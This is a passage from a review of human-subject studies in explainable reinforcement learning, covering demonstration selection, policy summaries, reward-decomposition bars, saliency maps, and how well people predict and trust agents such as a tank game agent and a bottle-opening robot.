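In two experiments, 162 participants learned which features mattered in three grid games, but not their weights. Abstract shapes replaced objects such as mud so that people could not rely on everyday assumptions. After watching the agent, participants had to produce its best path in six new grids per game, and only an optimal path counted as correct. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) ran a similar test in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using a difficulty measure that also accounted for what the person already believed.

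| Experiments | Participants analysed | Easy tests | Medium tests | Hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 162 | 89% | 68% | 36% |
| 2022 | 212 | 86% | 71% | 40% |

The measure clearly predicts which situations people will find hard, but it worked much less well for choosing which examples to show them. In the first 2021 experiment, people who saw the examples that scored as most informative were right 61% of the time, compared with 65% for moderately informative examples and 67% for the least informative. These differences were not significant, but people also rated the highest-scoring examples as the least informative. They saw only two or three examples per game, which would be enough for a perfect reasoner but probably not for a person.

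In the second experiment, everyone saw five examples per game. Lee and colleagues expected people to learn best if the examples became gradually harder, but the reverse order worked equally well. People who saw only highly informative examples got 46% of the hard tests right, compared with 34% for those who had worked up to them (p = 0.05). People also did better when each example was uncluttered and looked similar to the one before, which made it easy to connect a change in the robot's path to a change in the grid. They got 45% of the hard tests right with these examples, compared with 31% when the examples were cluttered and looked very different from each other (p < 0.001).

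People who saw highly informative examples did better on hard tests, but they may have been copying what they saw. The same area determines both an example's informativeness and a test's difficulty, so hard tests tend to resemble highly informative examples. Participants' comments partly support this explanation. Two coders read 47 comments and judged that 25 or 27, depending on the coder, described working out what the agent valued, seven or nine described memorising its moves, and the rest were unclear.

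### Examples that contradict what people expect

The 2021 method compared the robot's path with alternatives in which it makes one different move and then behaves optimally again. Some of these alternatives make little sense to a person, such as starting to go around the mud and then driving into it. In the 2022 study, Lee and colleagues instead sampled reward functions that the person might currently believe the robot has, worked out what a robot with each one would do, and compared those paths with the robot's actual path.

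The algorithm chooses each example to eliminate as many as possible of the reward functions the person might still believe, then updates its estimate of her beliefs. For example, a person who has seen the robot take a two-step detour around mud knows that it dislikes mud but not how much, so she may expect it to take a four-step detour as well. Showing the robot drive through the mud when the detour would take four steps corrects her.

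People who saw these examples did better on hard tests than people who saw examples chosen by the older method (44% vs. 37%, p = 0.048) but worse on easy ones (83% vs. 90%, p = 0.002), with no significant difference overall. They also reported more mental effort. Lee and colleagues suggest that the first few examples may have differed too much from what people expected.

The experimenters gave every group the same number of examples and chose sets that ruled out equally many reward functions. An ideal observer would have estimated the weights equally precisely in every group. The choice of examples still affected which predictions people got right.

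### Checking what each person has learned

A program that teaches with a fixed sequence of examples cannot adjust when a person misunderstands one. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, added tests between the lessons. Their program uses a particle filter to track the person's likely beliefs. Li and colleagues also used a particle filter, but their simulated human used it to track a robot's beliefs.

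Each lesson covers one point, such as the minimum penalty for crossing mud. The person watches examples and then predicts the robot's path in a new grid. If she gets it wrong, the program shows her the correct path, a simpler example of the point she missed, and another test. If she fails again, it keeps testing and correcting her until she predicts a path correctly. The program also updates its estimate of what she believes after every answer.

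The experimenters compared three groups of 68 people in two games. One group only watched examples, another also took tests and saw the correct answers, and the third went through the full procedure. Afterwards, everyone predicted the agent's path in six unseen grids per game. The table shows their average regret, which is how much less reward their predicted paths earned than the best path.

| Teaching method | Average regret |
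|---|---|
| Examples only | 0.42 |
| Examples, tests and correct answers | 0.29 |
| Full procedure | 0.24 |

The full procedure reduced regret by 43% compared with examples alone (p = 0.027). The middle group did not differ significantly from either of the others. Most of the benefit came from the harder game, in which the agent must decide whether to fetch a skateboard that makes movement easier. Regret in that game was 0.33 with the full procedure and 0.62 with examples alone. People's ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.41), so the ratings did not reflect the improvement in their predictions.

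It is hard to say what caused the improvement. Lee and colleagues gave each group the same median number of examples and tests, but people who struggled under the full procedure kept going until they succeeded, so they may have had more practice than those who struggled in the other groups. The tests also let people practise the task they were later scored on. Still, better selection and correction made people's predictions considerably more accurate without telling them the robot's weights or the reasons for its choices.

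*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) proposes a fully Bayesian way to choose which of an agent's states and actions to show. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) uses a particle filter like the one in the 2024 study to choose examples and tests, but everyone gets the same curriculum.

### Summaries that suit the way people reason

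*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) uses a simpler method, without a model of the learner, to summarise an agent's behaviour. The summaries are meant to help people choose between agents and decide when to trust one to work alone. Sanneman and Shah took their rule from *HIGHLIGHTS*: show the situations in which a mistake would most reduce the agent's reward.

The situations with the most at stake don't always reveal the most about an agent's weights. In the two-route example, suppose the agent's weight on time is 0.9. On the old map, route A is worth 3.6 and route B 0.2, a difference of 3.4. On the new map the difference is only 0.7, so a summary that chose a single trip by its stakes would show the old map. But an agent with a weight of 0.4 would also take route A on the old map, whereas it would take route B on the new one, so the new map is more useful to someone trying to learn the agent's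 values. The old map may be enough for someone who wants to know whether the agent avoids serious mistakes.

How people use the examples also matters. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways people might predict an agent's action in a new situation. They might infer the agent's reward function and work out what it would do. Or they might imitate, recalling the most similar situation they have seen and expecting the same action, without thinking about goals.

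Lage and colleagues wrote an algorithm to choose examples for each kind of learner. For learners who infer rewards, it looks for the examples that eliminate the most reward functions. For imitators, who extend the actions they have seen to similar states, it looks for the examples that leave the fewest wrong predictions. In simulations with a grid, a small Pacman game and a model of HIV treatment, learners almost always did best with examples chosen for their own kind. Examples chosen for another kind sometimes worked just as well, but usually much worse.

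They then asked 147 people to predict an agent's actions on the grid or in the HIV simulator after seeing one of the two kinds of summary. People reasoned differently in different settings, and matching the summary to their reasoning improved their predictions in some cases. Lee and colleagues take this study as a sign that people are more likely to imitate when a task is unfamiliar. The same summary may therefore not suit both beginners and experts. The best summary also depends on the task. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, a 2025 study of agent teams, people answered questions about coordination better from a summary of how the agents work together than from separate graphs of each agent's behaviour.

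Examples that are badly matched to the situations people are asked about can leave them worse off than guessing. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022), participants watched ten examples of an agent and then tried to recognise its behaviour from a different starting point. They were right 4% of the time after random examples, 15% after examples of critical states, and 36% after examples that began in states the agent would not normally reach. Guessing would beat 4% on any question with fewer than 25 options, so the random examples seem to have misled people about what the agent would do elsewhere. However, each group had only ten participants, and the three groups' scores were much closer (63%, 64% and 69%) when they predicted whether the agent would succeed.

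### Judging whether an agent has improved

People who correct an agent need to know whether the correction worked. Separate summaries of the old and new versions may not help much, because neither shows how the other version would have acted in the same situation. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, proposed showing people situations where two agents disagree. *Assessing Policy Updates*, by Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, tests a related idea with an agent that changes in response to feedback.

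The agent collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. It scored 4 points for a blue ball, 2 for a green one, −2 for a red one, −3 for lava and −0.1 per step. Participants knew this scoring rule, so they did not have to infer any values. In each of five rounds, they watched the agent and corrected its moves. A program then selected the ready-made policy that agreed best with their corrections. This policy was not always an improvement, and the experimenters told participants so.

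Of the 280 participants in the analysis, 69 received only a notice that the agent had changed. The others saw the old and new policies side by side and decided which to keep. One group saw them on the board they had just commented on, another on a random board, and a third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. The experimenters counted a choice as correct if the chosen policy scored better on average across 18 boards.

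When the new policy was worse, people who saw the board with the greatest contrast chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for those who saw the original board (p = 0.0002). Those who saw the original board had seen an error disappear and concluded, often wrongly, that the agent was better in general. The original board was better for judging whether the agent had improved on that same board. People who saw it recognised such an improvement in 89.8% of cases, compared with 77.7% for those who saw the high-contrast board.

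The high-contrast group also finished with good agents, which averaged 9.77 points, compared with 9.02 for the random-board group and 8.11 for the group that saw no demonstration. The comparison with the no-demonstration group is less informative because its participants had to accept every update, including the 35% or so that made the agent worse overall. The comparison between boards is stronger evidence, because all three groups that saw demonstrations watched two policies side by side without being told why they differed, and the choice of board alone changed accuracy on harmful updates by 30 percentage points.

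However, the program had to calculate both policies' scores to find the high-contrast board. A large difference on one board is a strong clue to which policy is better overall, so the program had already done part of the participants' work. It could calculate the scores because the scoring rule was known, but the rule often isn't known for an agent whose users want different things.

### Whether chosen behaviour is an explanation

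Researchers disagree about whether to call these examples explanations. Sanneman and Shah include demonstrations among their techniques for explaining rewards, and *Assessing Policy Updates* describes its side-by-side displays as explanations of change. Lage and colleagues cite the AI researcher Tim Miller's definition of an explanation as a causal answer to a why-question, and describe their own summaries as a non-causal account of what an agent does.

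When reading these experiments, it helps to ask how someone chose the examples. A random drive shows a passenger only the car's behaviour. Huang and colleagues' algorithm uses the car's true weights to find situations that reveal them, so its selection gives the passenger extra information, although the car's movements are equally real in both cases. By that standard, deliberately chosen behaviour is an explanation even without commentary. It can also mislead as an explanation can, because a designer who showed only the car's polite merges would give a false impression without showing anything untrue.

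Viewers might learn still more if they knew why they were being shown each example, much as Yuan and colleagues' scouts learn more from a person's answers by assuming that the person is trying to teach them. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues tested this by telling only some participants how the examples had been chosen.

This distinction affects how to interpret several earlier results. In the game by Yuan and colleagues, the scouts proposed the path that scored best on the map they were on, and nobody selected those maps to reveal the scouts' weights. The finding that people could not infer the weights from proposals alone therefore applies to unselected behaviour, and people might have learned more from a short series of well-chosen maps. The similar-situation video that did so well in the study by Towers and colleagues is an intermediate case, since a program picked the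 clip to resemble the question but not to expose the agent's goal. Septon and colleagues' result holds up better than most because their reward bars beat two selections of video, although neither selection was designed to reveal the agent's rewards.

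## A strategy game that tests both description and prediction

Participants in Gajcin and Dusparic's study could predict most of an agent's moves but could barely tell which priorities it had. An earlier experiment, reported in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), came closer to the opposite result. Participants predicted what an agent would attack next and described how it made its decisions. Those who saw two kinds of explanation together described the agent better than those who saw none, but there is no good evidence that they predicted its actions better. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the team's fuller analysis.

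### The game and the four groups

The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants. At each decision point it must attack one of the objects around it, which may be forts, towns, cities or other tanks. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points when its friends are harmed. Once it destroys its target, it moves to a new map with whatever health it has left and continues until it dies. Anderson and colleagues built the game themselves because people watching a commercial strategy game can easily miss the decisions that matter to the experimenter. With four quadrants to choose from, a random guess is right 25% of the time.

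The 124 participants, recruited at Oregon State University, had never taken a course in AI and were not studying computer science. The experimenters divided them into four groups of 30 to 32. The control group saw only what the agent did and how its score changed. In addition to this, the second group saw saliency maps, the third saw reward decomposition bars, and the fourth saw both.

All participants watched the same 14 decisions. At each one, they first clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack and wrote down why. They then saw the agent's choice and the explanation given to their group. They could draw on explanations of earlier decisions but not of the one they were predicting, so this is close to a held-out test. After the last decision, they described the agent's method in their own words.

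### Splitting the expected reward into bars

An agent's Q-values show which action it prefers and by how much, but not why. Reward decomposition keeps a separate Q-value for each source of reward, and the total is their sum:

Q(state, action) = Q₁(state, action) + Q₂(state, action) + …

Suppose the agent can attack a large fort or a small one, and its reward has three sources. (The numbers here are invented.)

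| Source of expected reward | Attack the large fort | Attack the small fort |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging enemy forts | +60 | +25 |
| Destroying enemy forts | +40 | +110 |
| Harming friends | −30 | −80 |
| **Total Q-value** | **70** | **55** |

The agent attacks the large fort. The bars show that it expects more reward from enemies at the small fort (135, compared with 100), but rejects that fort because it expects to do more harm to friends afterwards. A person who saw only the totals might conclude that the agent simply likes large targets. Anderson and colleagues' agent had six sources of reward, so participants saw 24 bars at each decision, six for each of the four possible actions. Later experiments by Septon and colleagues and by Amitai and colleagues used the same kind of bars.

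It may seem odd for an attack on an enemy fort to have a large negative bar for harming friends. The real agent's bars often looked like this because of how it learned. After each action in training, it updated the Q-value for each source by a rule called SARSA:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (reward just received + γ × Q of the next action)

The learning rate α was 0.1 and the discount factor γ was 0.9. If an attack had a Q-value of −20 for harming friends but harmed nobody, and the next action had a Q-value of −50, the attack's new value would be 0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × (−50)), or −22.5, which is worse because of what might follow the attack.

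During training, the agent sometimes explored by acting at random, so it sometimes attacked its friends, and its Q-values came to include the expected harm from these attacks. After training, the random moves stopped and the agent apparently never attacked a friend unless it had no other option, but its Q-values still included that harm. Anderson and colleagues call this flaw "paranoia". It could even lower the value the agent assigned to surviving, because a tank that lives longer has more chances to hurt its friends. The bars showed the agent's estimates accurately, but those estimates were wrong about how it would behave after training.

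### Heat maps of objects

Saliency maps for images usually come from changing individual pixels and measuring how much the output changes. Anderson and colleagues changed whole objects instead, since a person thinks about a fort, not its pixels. They removed a tank, turned a friend into an enemy, made a large object small, swapped a city for a fort, or raised and lowered an object's health by 30%. An object's brightness on the map depended on how much the Q-value rose or fell. Each of the five kinds of change had its own map, and the maps were shown in a row.

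For example, suppose attacking an enemy fort has a Q-value of 70, which would drop to −40 if the fort were friendly. The fort's score on the friend-or-enemy map is then 110. If changing the fort's health moves the Q-value by at most 9, its score on the health map is 9.

The experimenters then divided each score by the largest score that the same kind of change had produced in 16,855 games. If the largest scores were 200 for the friend-or-enemy map and 12 for the health map, the fort would have a brightness of 0.55 on the first and 0.75 on the second. A participant comparing the two would think that health mattered more, although it had less than a tenth of the effect. Like the Pacman heat maps, these maps also don't show whether a change made the attack more or less attractive.

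### How people described the agent

The experimenters scored the descriptions with a rubric, awarding 25 points for each of four basic ideas: the agent acts consistently, it tries to maximise its score, it attacks enemies and not friends, and it prefers large, healthy targets (12.5 points for each half). Participants could earn a few more points for subtler observations and lose some for errors, such as believing that the agent tries to preserve its own tank. This is a looser test than ranking goals or setting sliders, because it covers the agent's method as well as its priorities and doesn't require weights.

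The group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (F = 8.369, p = 0.005). Judging from the test statistics, the gap was about 23 points, which is three-quarters of a standard deviation and nearly the value of one basic idea. Neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement over the control group.

To separate the effects of the two explanations, Anderson and colleagues compared everyone who had seen bars with everyone who had not (p = 0.0123), then did the same for saliency maps (p = 0.0858). They take the results as a sign that each explanation had its own strengths. But both comparisons put the group that saw both explanations on one side and the control group, which saw neither, on the other. Both would therefore favour the explanations even if bars and maps helped only when shown together.

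Some ideas came up more often in particular groups. Half the participants saw bars and almost exactly half saw maps, so if an explanation made no difference, about half the people who mentioned an idea should have seen that explanation.

| What participants noticed | People who mentioned it | How many had seen the relevant explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to maximise its score | 46 | 36 had seen bars |
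| It considers future rewards | 13 | 9 had seen bars |
| It expects too much harm to friends | 8 | 8 had seen bars |
| It acts differently when close to death | 15 | 10 had seen maps |

The second and fourth rows are weak evidence, since splits like these often occur by chance. The third is stronger. If the bars made no difference, the chance that all eight people would come from the half that saw them would be only about 1 in 300, although Anderson and colleagues picked this result out of 18 categories. The highest-scoring participant, who had both explanations, worked out that the agent had come to treat its own destruction as a benefit and was attacking the largest, healthiest fort to take more damage. This would be hard to discover by watching an agent that avoids attacking its friends. Still, 54 of the 62 people who saw the bars did not mention the flaw.

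The first row shows the largest difference, but participants may have learned this idea, that the agent maximises its score, from the introduction to the bars. In the tutorial, the experimenters described the bars as "the AI's prediction for the score it will receive in the future". Remembering that sentence would have helped participants state the idea, which was worth 25 points. Of those who saw bars, 58% mentioned it, compared with 16% of the others, a difference worth about 10 points on the average description. A rough calculation from the test statistics puts the whole advantage of seeing bars at about 14 points, so most of it could have come from this one idea.

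Explanations also seem to have mattered less to people who already knew the genre. In the control group, people with at least ten hours' experience of strategy games wrote better descriptions (a correlation of 0.44). The correlation was near zero with bars (−0.02) and slightly negative with both explanations (−0.19). The bars may have given newcomers information that experienced players could work out for themselves, but each group had few newcomers, and two groups had only about four or five. People who saw bars reported significantly more mental demand than those who saw only maps (p = 0.007).

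### How well people predicted it

Accuracy varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group showed any sign of improving over the 14 decisions. Even after studying a dozen explanations, people were apparently no better at predicting the agent than at the start. The decisions differed in difficulty, though, which could have hidden a gradual improvement.

| Decisions | What was distinctive | Results |
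|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5, 13 | The choice was easy | At least 75% of the control group were right |
| 10, 12 | The agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies | No group did better than guessing |
| 4, 7 | The agent ignored an enemy tank | No group did better than guessing, but people with bars did better than people without |
| 6, 9, 11 | No common feature reported | The control group did best and the group with both explanations did worst |

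The enemy tanks are the clearest case in which the bars may have helped people predict. The agent ignored tanks unless no other enemy was on the map. Most people expected it to attack the tank at decision 4, because the tank was weak or threatened a friend. Only 19 people were right, and 13 of them had seen bars. According to the rules, the agent earned points for damaging enemies, but none of its six sources of reward covered damage to enemy tanks. People could learn this from the bars. One participant who had seen them explained that destroying an enemy base was worth more than destroying a tank.

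Anderson and colleagues attribute the poor results at decisions 6, 9 and 11 to overload. Participants with both explanations had to read all the bars and four rows of saliency maps, while the group with only maps saw one row. At every decision, having both explanations added more time than the bars alone and a single row of maps alone added combined. Participants with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined, even though the limit was 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 for each of the rest. One participant said it was confusing to work out the main factor from the maps and bars.

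The extra time and effort are well documented, but it is less clear that they made people's predictions worse. If the four groups did not really differ, chance would still put the control group first and the group with both explanations last at about one decision in twelve. That order would occur three or more times in about one experiment in ten. The group with both explanations also did best at decisions 10 and 12, though no better than guessing.

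Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed these data in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* because they suspected that scoring each prediction as right or wrong was too crude. At the first decision, the Q-values of the four options were 31, −28, −284 and −313. The original scoring gave zero both to someone who predicted the second-best action, and was off by 59 points, and to someone who predicted the worst, and was off by 344. Koujalgi and colleagues instead added up how far each person's predictions fell short of the agent's choices over all 14 decisions. The groups still did not differ significantly, whether the shortfall was measured in points (p = 0.8741) or in rank (p = 0.5947).

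They also ran a new experiment with 86 people and an agent that played a four-in-a-row game on a board of 36 squares. Each of eight groups saw a different selection from three charts of the agent's estimates, with one group seeing none. Ten people correctly predicted the first of four moves, three predicted each of the next two, and 80 predicted the last, so nearly all the moves were too hard or too easy to reveal a difference between groups. With partial credit, the only significant result was that people who saw one pair of charts made worse predictions about the first move (p = 0.0423).

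The explanations may still have affected prediction. With about 30 people per group, the study could have missed a modest benefit, and benefits at some decisions could have cancelled out harm at others. Anderson and colleagues conclude that it "remains unclear" whether the bars helped people predict the agent's actions.

### Why a better description may not lead to better predictions

A description of the agent can get full marks under the rubric and still lead to a wrong prediction. According to the rubric, the agent prefers large, healthy enemies. Someone who applied this rule at decisions 10 and 12 would have chosen the strongest of the similar enemies, but the agent attacked a different one. At decision 6, a control participant correctly predicted the target, reasoning that it had the least health of any enemy. A participant with both explanations predicted the wrong target, and one of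 her reasons was that the agent "attacks enemies with more HP" (health points). Anderson and colleagues present her answer as an example of overload, but she was also applying a rule that is correct under the rubric.

The rule is generally true, but it leaves out how much of one thing the agent will give up to gain another. In the two-fort example, someone who knows that the agent values damage to enemies and dislikes harm to friends still has to estimate all six bars to tell which total is higher.

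Participants' reasons for their predictions suggest that some of them attempted this. People who had seen only bars tried to predict the next set of bars about 3.5 times in 14 decisions. Those who had seen both explanations predicted the next explanation 3.3 times, nearly always the bars, and those who had seen only maps predicted the next map about once. Predicting the bars is a sensible strategy if a person can do it accurately, since the agent always takes the action with the highest total. But the bars are the output of neural networks trained on 30,000 games, and participants had seen at most 13 examples plus a few in the tutorial. The bars-only group also referred to the current state of the game less often than the other groups, 9.1 times compared with 11.6 in the control group. They may have been looking at the bars when the game map would have been more useful.

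The reverse is also possible. At decision 5, there was only one enemy, and almost everyone predicted that the agent would attack it. A person could make that prediction while believing that the agent was protecting its friends, trying to survive or choosing the nearest enemy.

The timing of the two tests also matters, because participants wrote their descriptions after all 14 explanations but made their first prediction before seeing any explanation outside the tutorial. Someone who first understood the agent at decision 12 could write an excellent description but would have only two predictions left in which to use that understanding. The experimenters could have tested for this by adding a block of new decisions to predict at the end. They could also check whether the people who wrote the best descriptions made the best predictions. Anderson and colleagues compared groups on each measure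 but did not report how individuals' two scores were related.

If the researchers had collected only the descriptions, they could have reported that the combined explanation works. They would have had little reason to think that any of the explanations worked if they had collected only the predictions. A study that tests only value inference therefore cannot show that its explanations help people anticipate what an agent will do. Researchers who test only prediction can miss a discovery like the agent's exaggerated estimate of harm, which would matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to use the agent.

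The team went on to test this last kind of judgement. Looking back in *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (2021), Dodge, Anderson and colleagues suspected that part of the problem was that people had to invent their own way of studying an agent. They adapted the after-action review, a routine the US Army developed in the 1970s, in which people say what should happen, then what did happen and why. Participants who followed it while assessing a new agent reported 13.2 problems on average, compared with 6.3 for participants who had the same explanations without the routine (p < 0.0001). Those who followed the routine also found more of the agent's ten known flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct.

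## Predicting the next move of a bottle-opening robot

The strategy game gave no good evidence that explanations helped people predict the agent. *A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) reports a clearer result with a robot that opens medicine bottles. People who had seen a live display of the robot's plan later predicted 64% of its actions without the display, compared with 48% for people who had only watched the robot. The experiment was mainly about trust, though, and the researchers used these predictions as a second measure of it.

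### How the robot chose its actions

Some medicine bottles have safety caps that open only if you push or pinch them as well as twist them. A video doesn't show how hard someone is pressing on a cap, so Edmonds and colleagues recorded 64 demonstrations by people wearing a glove with force sensors. The robot learned two models from these demonstrations.

The first model was a grammar of actions. Just as a grammar of English describes which words can follow each other, this model gave the probability of each possible next action, given the actions so far. In one example, a robot that has just grasped the cap has a 60% chance of pushing it next and a 40% chance of pinching it. The second model, which dealt with touch, translated the forces on the robot's gripper into the equivalent forces on a human hand, then estimated what a demonstrator would have done next.

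The robot combined the two models to choose an action. In simplified form:

P(next action | past actions, touch) ∝ P(next action | past actions) × P(next action | touch)

Suppose the touch model gives pushing a probability of 20% and pinching 80% (both numbers are invented). Multiplying these by the grammar's probabilities gives 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for pushing and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for pinching, so the robot pinches, although the grammar alone favoured pushing. The robot made 31 attempts at each of five bottles, and it succeeded significantly more often with both models than with either one alone.

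### Explanations that disappear before the test

Each model provided a live display. The plan display was a diagram of the robot's steps that updated with every action. The force display showed the gripper's palm in colours from green (no force) to red (strong force). One group of participants saw the plan display beside the videos, another saw the force display, and a third saw both. A fourth group read a text summary at the end of each video. The researchers wrote these summaries themselves from the robot's plan. In one, they wrote that the robot had succeeded because it "pushed on the cap three times and twisted the cap twice". The fifth group saw only the videos.

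The analysis covered 150 students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), with 30 in each group. They first watched two videos, one of the robot opening a bottle and one of it failing to open the same bottle. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they trusted or believed that the robot could open a medicine bottle.

After that, participants watched a new, successful run with the same bottle. The video stopped after each action, and they chose the robot's next one from eight options: push, pinch, pull, twist, grasp or release the cap, move the arm into position, or do nothing. Nobody saw an explanation during this phase.

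Edmonds and colleagues removed the displays before participants made their predictions, to test what people had learned from the displays. If the plan display had stayed on the screen, participants could have read the answer from it, as they could from the full explanations in the scout game. All five groups also made their predictions from the same screen, so no one had to deal with extra charts, which may have overloaded people in the strategy game.

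### Trust and prediction in the five groups

| What participants saw with the first two videos | Average trust rating | Actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and force displays | 82.6 | 64.4% |
| Plan display | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Force display | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| No explanation | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Text summary | 70.1 | 59.3% |
| *Guessing* | | *12.5%* |

The trust ratings differed significantly between the groups (F = 2.848, p = 0.026). People who saw both displays gave higher ratings than people who saw no explanation (p = 0.019) or the text summary (p = 0.022). The plan display alone also led to higher ratings than no explanation (p = 0.027) or the summary (p = 0.030). The force display alone made no significant difference.

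Prediction accuracy also differed between groups (F = 3.123, p = 0.017), and every group did much better than guessing. People who saw both displays (p = 0.002), the plan display alone (p = 0.004) or the text summary (p = 0.036) predicted significantly better than those who had no explanation. No other pair of groups differed significantly.

The evidence is stronger for prediction than for trust. A significance threshold adjusted for the ten pairs of groups would be 0.005. The two groups that saw the plan meet this threshold for prediction, but the text group does not. None of the differences in trust meet it.

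Adding the force display to the plan display raised accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, even though touch was important to the robot, especially for the cap it had to pinch. An explanation can therefore show what drives an agent's choices and still do little to help people predict them.

Edmonds and colleagues recruited 163 students and excluded 13 who failed a test of whether they understood the force display. If only the two groups that saw this display took the test, the exclusions could have favoured those groups by removing their least attentive members. This would not explain why the group that saw only the plan display did nearly as well as the group that saw both.

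The groups rank in the same order on both measures, except that the text group came last for trust and third for prediction. Edmonds and colleagues conclude that a good explanation should describe the robot's steps and appear while the robot is acting. The trust ratings give this some support, but the predictions do not show that timing matters, because the text group did not differ significantly from either group that saw the plan. The text summary was also less detailed than the plan display, so even a clear difference between them could have come from content rather than timing.

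### What people may have learned

Edmonds's dissertation, *Learning How and Why* (2021), lists the actions from one run: approach, grasp, push, twist, release, move, grasp, push, twist, release, move, grasp, push, pull. Most of the run repeats a cycle of five actions. If the run in the test was similar, someone who remembered what usually follows each action could predict 12 of the 13 actions after the first, missing only the final pull.

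Pushing is the hardest part of this cycle to learn from a video, because the gripper is already on the cap and barely moves. Edmonds and colleagues describe the push as impossible to see. In the sample run, a person who never realised that the robot was pushing would get three of the 13 predictions wrong, losing 23 percentage points of accuracy. The plan display improved accuracy by 16 points, so its whole benefit could have come from showing people that the robot was pushing. The text summary also mentioned pushing, while the force display showed only that the gripper was pressing on something. This fits the groups' order by accuracy, although the text and force groups did not differ significantly. The researchers could test this explanation by comparing the groups' accuracy on pushes with their accuracy on the other actions.

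This may also be why explanations helped here but apparently not in the strategy game. The robot repeats a short routine, so a person who learns it from an explanation can use it again in the next run. The tank faced a new map at every decision, so there was no such routine to learn.

The 12.5% expected from guessing is easy to beat in such a repetitive task. Participants found out what the robot had done after each prediction, because the next video included it. Suppose someone learned nothing from the first two videos but could recognise every action in the test. In the sample run, she would have to guess the first six answers, but could then get six of the remaining seven right by remembering what had followed each action earlier. Her expected score would be about 52%, close to the 48% scored by the group with no explanation. That group's score is therefore weak evidence that two videos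 taught people much about the robot.

### Why predicting a robot is different from trusting it

Edmonds and colleagues treat both the trust rating and prediction accuracy as measures of trust, the first qualitative and the second quantitative. They presume that people who can predict a robot better also trust it more. However, they take their definition of trust from *Principles of trust for MAS*, a 1998 paper by Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone. That paper describes trust as a bet that involves risk, and uses a person's degree of trust to explain whether she will delegate a task. In another paper, Castelfranchi and Falcone add that the decision depends on how much risk she will accept. The students risked nothing when they predicted the robot's next action and did not have to decide whether to rely on it.

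Someone who knows how a robot fails can predict it accurately without trusting it. If she has noticed that it always twists the safety cap without pushing, she can predict the next twist and will not ask it to open her medicine. People also trust a surgeon without being able to say what the surgeon will do next. The text group is a small example of accuracy and trust differing, since it predicted better than the group with no explanation but gave a slightly lower average trust rating.

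UCLA Samueli's press release *In Robots We Trust?* (2019) claims that the participants who predicted the robot accurately were also those who trusted it most. The published analysis does not establish this, because it compares group averages and does not report whether participants with higher trust ratings made better predictions. A display could raise average trust and average prediction accuracy even if the people whose trust it raised were not the ones whose predictions it improved.

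More recent evidence also suggests measuring trust and prediction separately. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) showed 200 people 20 examples of how a simple program labelled restaurant reviews as positive or negative, then asked them to predict its labels for new sentences. In a statistical model that took account of people's other ratings, including how predictable they felt the program was, higher trust went with less accurate predictions. People who trusted the program also tended to feel they could predict it, so this result does not necessarily mean that trusting people did worse overall. Heat maps made people feel more able to predict the program than bar charts did, but the type of explanation had no significant effect on their accuracy. A program that labels reviews is very different from a robot with a task, but the study shows that measuring trust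 is a poor substitute for testing people's predictions.

The trust ratings also have a problem that *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (Miller, 2022) finds in most research on explanations. Researchers count higher trust as a success without knowing whether people ought to trust the system. All five groups watched the same robot succeed once and fail once, so a group with a higher average rating did not necessarily judge the robot's ability more accurately. The researchers had already counted the robot's successes in 31 attempts at each bottle. If they had asked participants to estimate those counts, they could have found out which explanation led to the most accurate expectations.

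### A routine with only one goal

Everyone knew that the robot's only goal was to open the bottle. It did not have to weigh, for example, speed against the risk of crushing the bottle, so people had no weights to infer. A participant who predicted every action correctly would have shown that she knew the robot's procedure, which is the kind of knowledge Lage and colleagues' imitators rely on. We could not learn from her predictions what the robot would do if two goals conflicted.

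The same laboratory later gave its robots several goals in the scout game. In the version described in Edmonds's dissertation, some participants estimated the scouts' weights and others predicted which goal each scout would pursue next. However, Yuan and colleagues reported only the estimates in their published experiment.

Two videos also give people very little experience of a robot. People who only watched might have caught up after ten, in which case the plan display would have saved time but taught nothing they could not learn by watching. There is some evidence of this pattern for trust. *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot* (Rosenthal and Carter, 2020) found that the effect of an explanation on people supervising a robot faded over several trials, until those who had received one trusted the robot as much as those who had not. Edmonds and colleagues tested people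 on only one run, so it is unknown whether an advantage in prediction fades in the same way.

That run was new to the participants, but the bottle was the same as before. The robot could also open a bottle with a cap that it had to pinch, which would have made a harder test. People who had memorised the push-and-twist routine would expect the robot to push this cap too. To predict the pinch, they would need to know that the robot changes its plan based on what it senses. The force display might have helped more with that than it did with predicting the same routine again.

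## Written explanations and next-action prediction

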